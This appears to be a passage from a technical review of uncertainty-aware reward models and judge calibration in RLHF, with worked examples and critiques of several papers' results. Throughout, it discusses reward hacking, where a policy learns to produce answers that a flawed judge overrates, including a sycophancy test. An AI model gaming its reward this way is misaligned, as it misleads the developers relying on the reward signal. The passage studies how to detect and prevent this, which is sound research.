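Even a penalty on epistemic uncertainty can discourage good answers when they are unfamiliar. Suppose an unusual answer has a mean reward of 2 with a variance of 3, and an ordinary one has a mean of 1 with a variance of 0.2. At β = 0.5, a policy that starts with equal probabilities and trains on the means produces the unusual answer 88% of the time. Subtracting the variance as a penalty lowers the rewards to −1 and 0.8, and the policy then produces the unusual answer 3% of the time.

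Penalising uncertainty helps when an answer's high score is an error. But if the answer really is better, the policy loses most of the benefit, and raters rarely get to see the answer and check whether its score was right. A developer who can collect new labels might therefore seek out uncertain answers while gathering data and penalise them only in the final training run. The failed run with PURM at λ = 50 and the weaker results with URM's strict limits are consistent with this kind of loss, although neither experiment measured exploration directly.

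### Holding the policy back where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the reward alone and change the KL constraint. They require that

average of σ²(x, y) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ≤ ε

so that a move towards an answer with a doubtful reward uses up more of the allowance ε. They give the best policy as π₀ · exp(r/(βσ²)). Suppose two answers to a prompt start with equal probability, the rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.5. If the variance is 1 for both, the policy writes the better-scoring answer 88% of the time. If it is 4 for both, the figure is 62%. So this method makes the policy cautious on a prompt where every answer is equally uncertain, which a subtracted penalty can't do.

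The formula is exact only if all the answers to a prompt have the same variance. Otherwise, its result depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. At β = 1, two answers with a reward of 1 and variances of 1 and 2 get exponents of 1 and 0.5, which favours the more certain answer. Subtracting 2 from both rewards changes the exponents to −1 and −0.5, which favours the less certain one. The full solution to the constrained problem replaces r with r − λ, where λ is a separate number for each prompt, and this removes the dependence on the zero point. Banerjee and Gopalan train with the constraint itself, so the error affects the interpretation more than the method.

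A simulation tested the idea with 1,000 possible answers, using squared distance between policies instead of KL divergence. When the variances of the reward estimates ranged from 3 to 100, the weighted and unweighted constraints gave the same average return, 4.64. But the standard deviation of the return across repeated draws was 0.04 with the weighted constraint and 0.13 with the unweighted one. When all the variances were between 70 and 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

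The weighting therefore made bad outcomes less likely but did not improve the average, and it helped only when some rewards were much more reliable than others. Banerjee and Gopalan assume that errors are normally distributed, independent between answers and zero on average, so the simulation leaves out the shared, systematic errors that do the most damage. They also trained a language model with an ensemble of ten reward models and report that the results matched their predictions.

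### A Bayesian reward without a penalty

Duan and colleagues used uncertainty to train a better reward model, then trained the policy on the reward itself. They used PPO on 20,000 prompts to train two policies with eight billion parameters each. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 50% of comparisons and the untrained version in 22%, and the rest were ties. Two people with PhDs each compared 50 pairs. One preferred the trained policy by 52% to 42%, and the other by 50% to 20%.

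These comparisons show that training helped, but not that the Bayesian reward model was responsible, because they compared the trained policy with the untrained one. The paper's accuracy tests do include policies trained with other reward models. It reports that average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for the first policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for the second. The starting averages don't match the individual scores in the same table, which average 67.5% and 62.1%. If the individual scores are correct, the second policy improved by only 0.2 percentage points.

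Another column in the table appears to show a policy trained with Skywork's single-score reward model. Recomputed in the same way, its averages are 67.5% and 62.8%, so the Bayesian model was 7.4 points ahead on the first policy and half a point behind on the second. Most of the 7.4-point lead comes from two of the eight tests. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, accuracy was 72.0% against 49.0%, and on the reading test RACE it was 83.3% against 53.9%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so a change in how it formats its answers seems a more likely explanation.

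Duan and colleagues also report a best-of-n test in which the true reward fell under heavy optimisation with a standard reward model but kept rising with theirs. This fits with their reward model's weaker preference for long answers. Neither result shows whether the spread their model assigns to an answer is useful during training.

### Could a tuned KL penalty do as much?

The ordinary KL penalty also keeps a policy away from unfamiliar answers, and it needs no uncertainty estimate. Hahami and colleagues point out that when the penalty's weight β is large, every pessimistic rule gives nearly the same result as the mean. A developer who already uses a strong KL penalty therefore has little to gain from an ensemble.

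Uncertainty can help only when it differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose answer A has an estimated and true reward of 1, while answer B has an estimated reward of 2 but a true reward of 0. Training on the estimates raises B's probability relative to A's at any β, although a larger β makes the increase smaller. If the estimate for B has a variance of 4, its pessimistic reward at β = 1 is 0, and training favours A. But if every ensemble member makes the same error about B, the variance is close to zero and the uncertainty penalty has almost no effect, while a larger β still limits the increase in B's relative probability.

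So the case for pessimism depends on how well the uncertainty estimate picks out individual errors, and the early ensembles of Gleave and Irving did this poorly. The training runs don't settle whether uncertainty helps, because Sun and colleagues compare several penalty weights and Lou and colleagues several limits, but neither paper reports a similar search over β for the single-score model. A fair test would tune both methods equally and compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Without such a test, part of PURM's and URM's advantage could come from restricting how much the policy changes overall.

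### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Another approach is to make the reward itself trustworthy and check that it stays trustworthy as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems from the MATH training set. Throughout training, they logged whether each answer was correct, collecting 25,600 on-policy answers for each reward. The rewards included the two judges from their earlier comparison, FxAI-DM and the next-word judge.

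Agnihotri and Kapoor had frozen both judges after calibrating them on the same 1,024 answers from four other language models. On the policy's answers, FxAI-DM's ECE was about half the next-word judge's (0.074 against 0.141). FxAI-DM's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, while the next-word judge's was 9 to 13 points below. Neither judge moved towards overestimating accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking in either run.

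| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Next-word judge | 75.5% |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics whatever the reward is. FxAI-DM clearly beat it, and did about as well as the answer key without seeing the correct answers. Its 1.3-point lead over the next-word judge may be due to chance, because each reward had only one training run and two evaluations of the same saved policy differed by almost a point.

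The lead could also come from better ranking rather than better calibration. When exactly one of a problem's eight answers was correct, FxAI-DM gave the correct answer the highest reward 59% of the time, and the next-word judge did so 52% of the time. To isolate the effect of calibration, Agnihotri and Kapoor would need to train with the same judge before and after the correction.

The reward was less reliable in a second experiment, which used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy usually failed. FxAI-DM was overconfident on these problems (28% against a true 17%), and its ECE rose to 0.11. After 50 steps, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key. The difference is again within the noise.

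Overestimating every answer by the same amount would have done no harm, because this version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The more likely problem is that the rewards for right and wrong answers were too close together. The answer key gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, which includes some credit for the correct steps before an error.

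### Correcting the reward as the policy changes

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they have not tested this. A hundred labels would at least have been enough to notice the 11-point gap, since the standard error is just under 4 percentage points if 17 of 100 answers are correct. A developer could run this check every few hundred steps with little effort.

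Repairing the reward is harder than noticing that its average is wrong. Rescaling the reward doesn't change how answers are ranked, so it can't stop the reward model from overrating a particular kind of bad answer. Fixing that requires labels for the overrated answers, which may be very rare before policy training.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers experts should label when a developer can afford only a few labels. The developer uses the labels to correct an AI judge once, then trains the policy against the corrected judge. The paper's simplest model has one good answer and many bad ones that the judge rates higher.

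Suppose there are 100 bad answers, which together make up 0.1% of the starting policy's output, and the judge scores each of them 4 points above the good answer. Training against this judge at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the trained policy writes bad answers 75% of the time. If the developer labels 100 answers from the starting policy, there is a 90% chance that none of them is bad, in which case the judge will appear accurate.

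Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the corrected reward r instead of the true reward h is at most

(1/(2β)) · C · Var(h − r)

The variance is measured over the answers the developer chose to label. C is the largest factor by which any policy that training might produce could make an answer more common than it is among the labelled answers. In the example, a bad answer is about 750 times as common after training as before, so if the developer labels the starting policy's answers, C is at least about 750 and the guarantee is very weak.

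To make C as small as possible, the developer labels a sample called the envelope, in which each answer's share is proportional to the highest probability it could have under any policy that training might produce. In practice, the developer trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, samples answers from it and gives extra weight to the rarer ones, because training against a corrected judge might make them common.

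In the simple model, a label corrects only the answer it belongs to. If there are 100 bad answers, about 1,540 labels from the envelope give a 95% probability of finding all of them. After 71,000 labels from the starting policy, there is still a 95% probability that the trained policy writes bad answers at least a quarter of the time. A real judge would generalise from its corrections, so both numbers of labels should be much smaller in practice. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the starting policy's answers did not.

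The method requires an extra training run against a judge that the developer already distrusts. It also assumes that the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the judge's, which, by the paper's own account, a developer usually can't verify. It corrects the judge only once, before the final run. The established alternative is to repeat RLHF in rounds, collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model each time. This keeps the labeled answers similar to what the policy currently writes, but every round needs new annotations and another training run.
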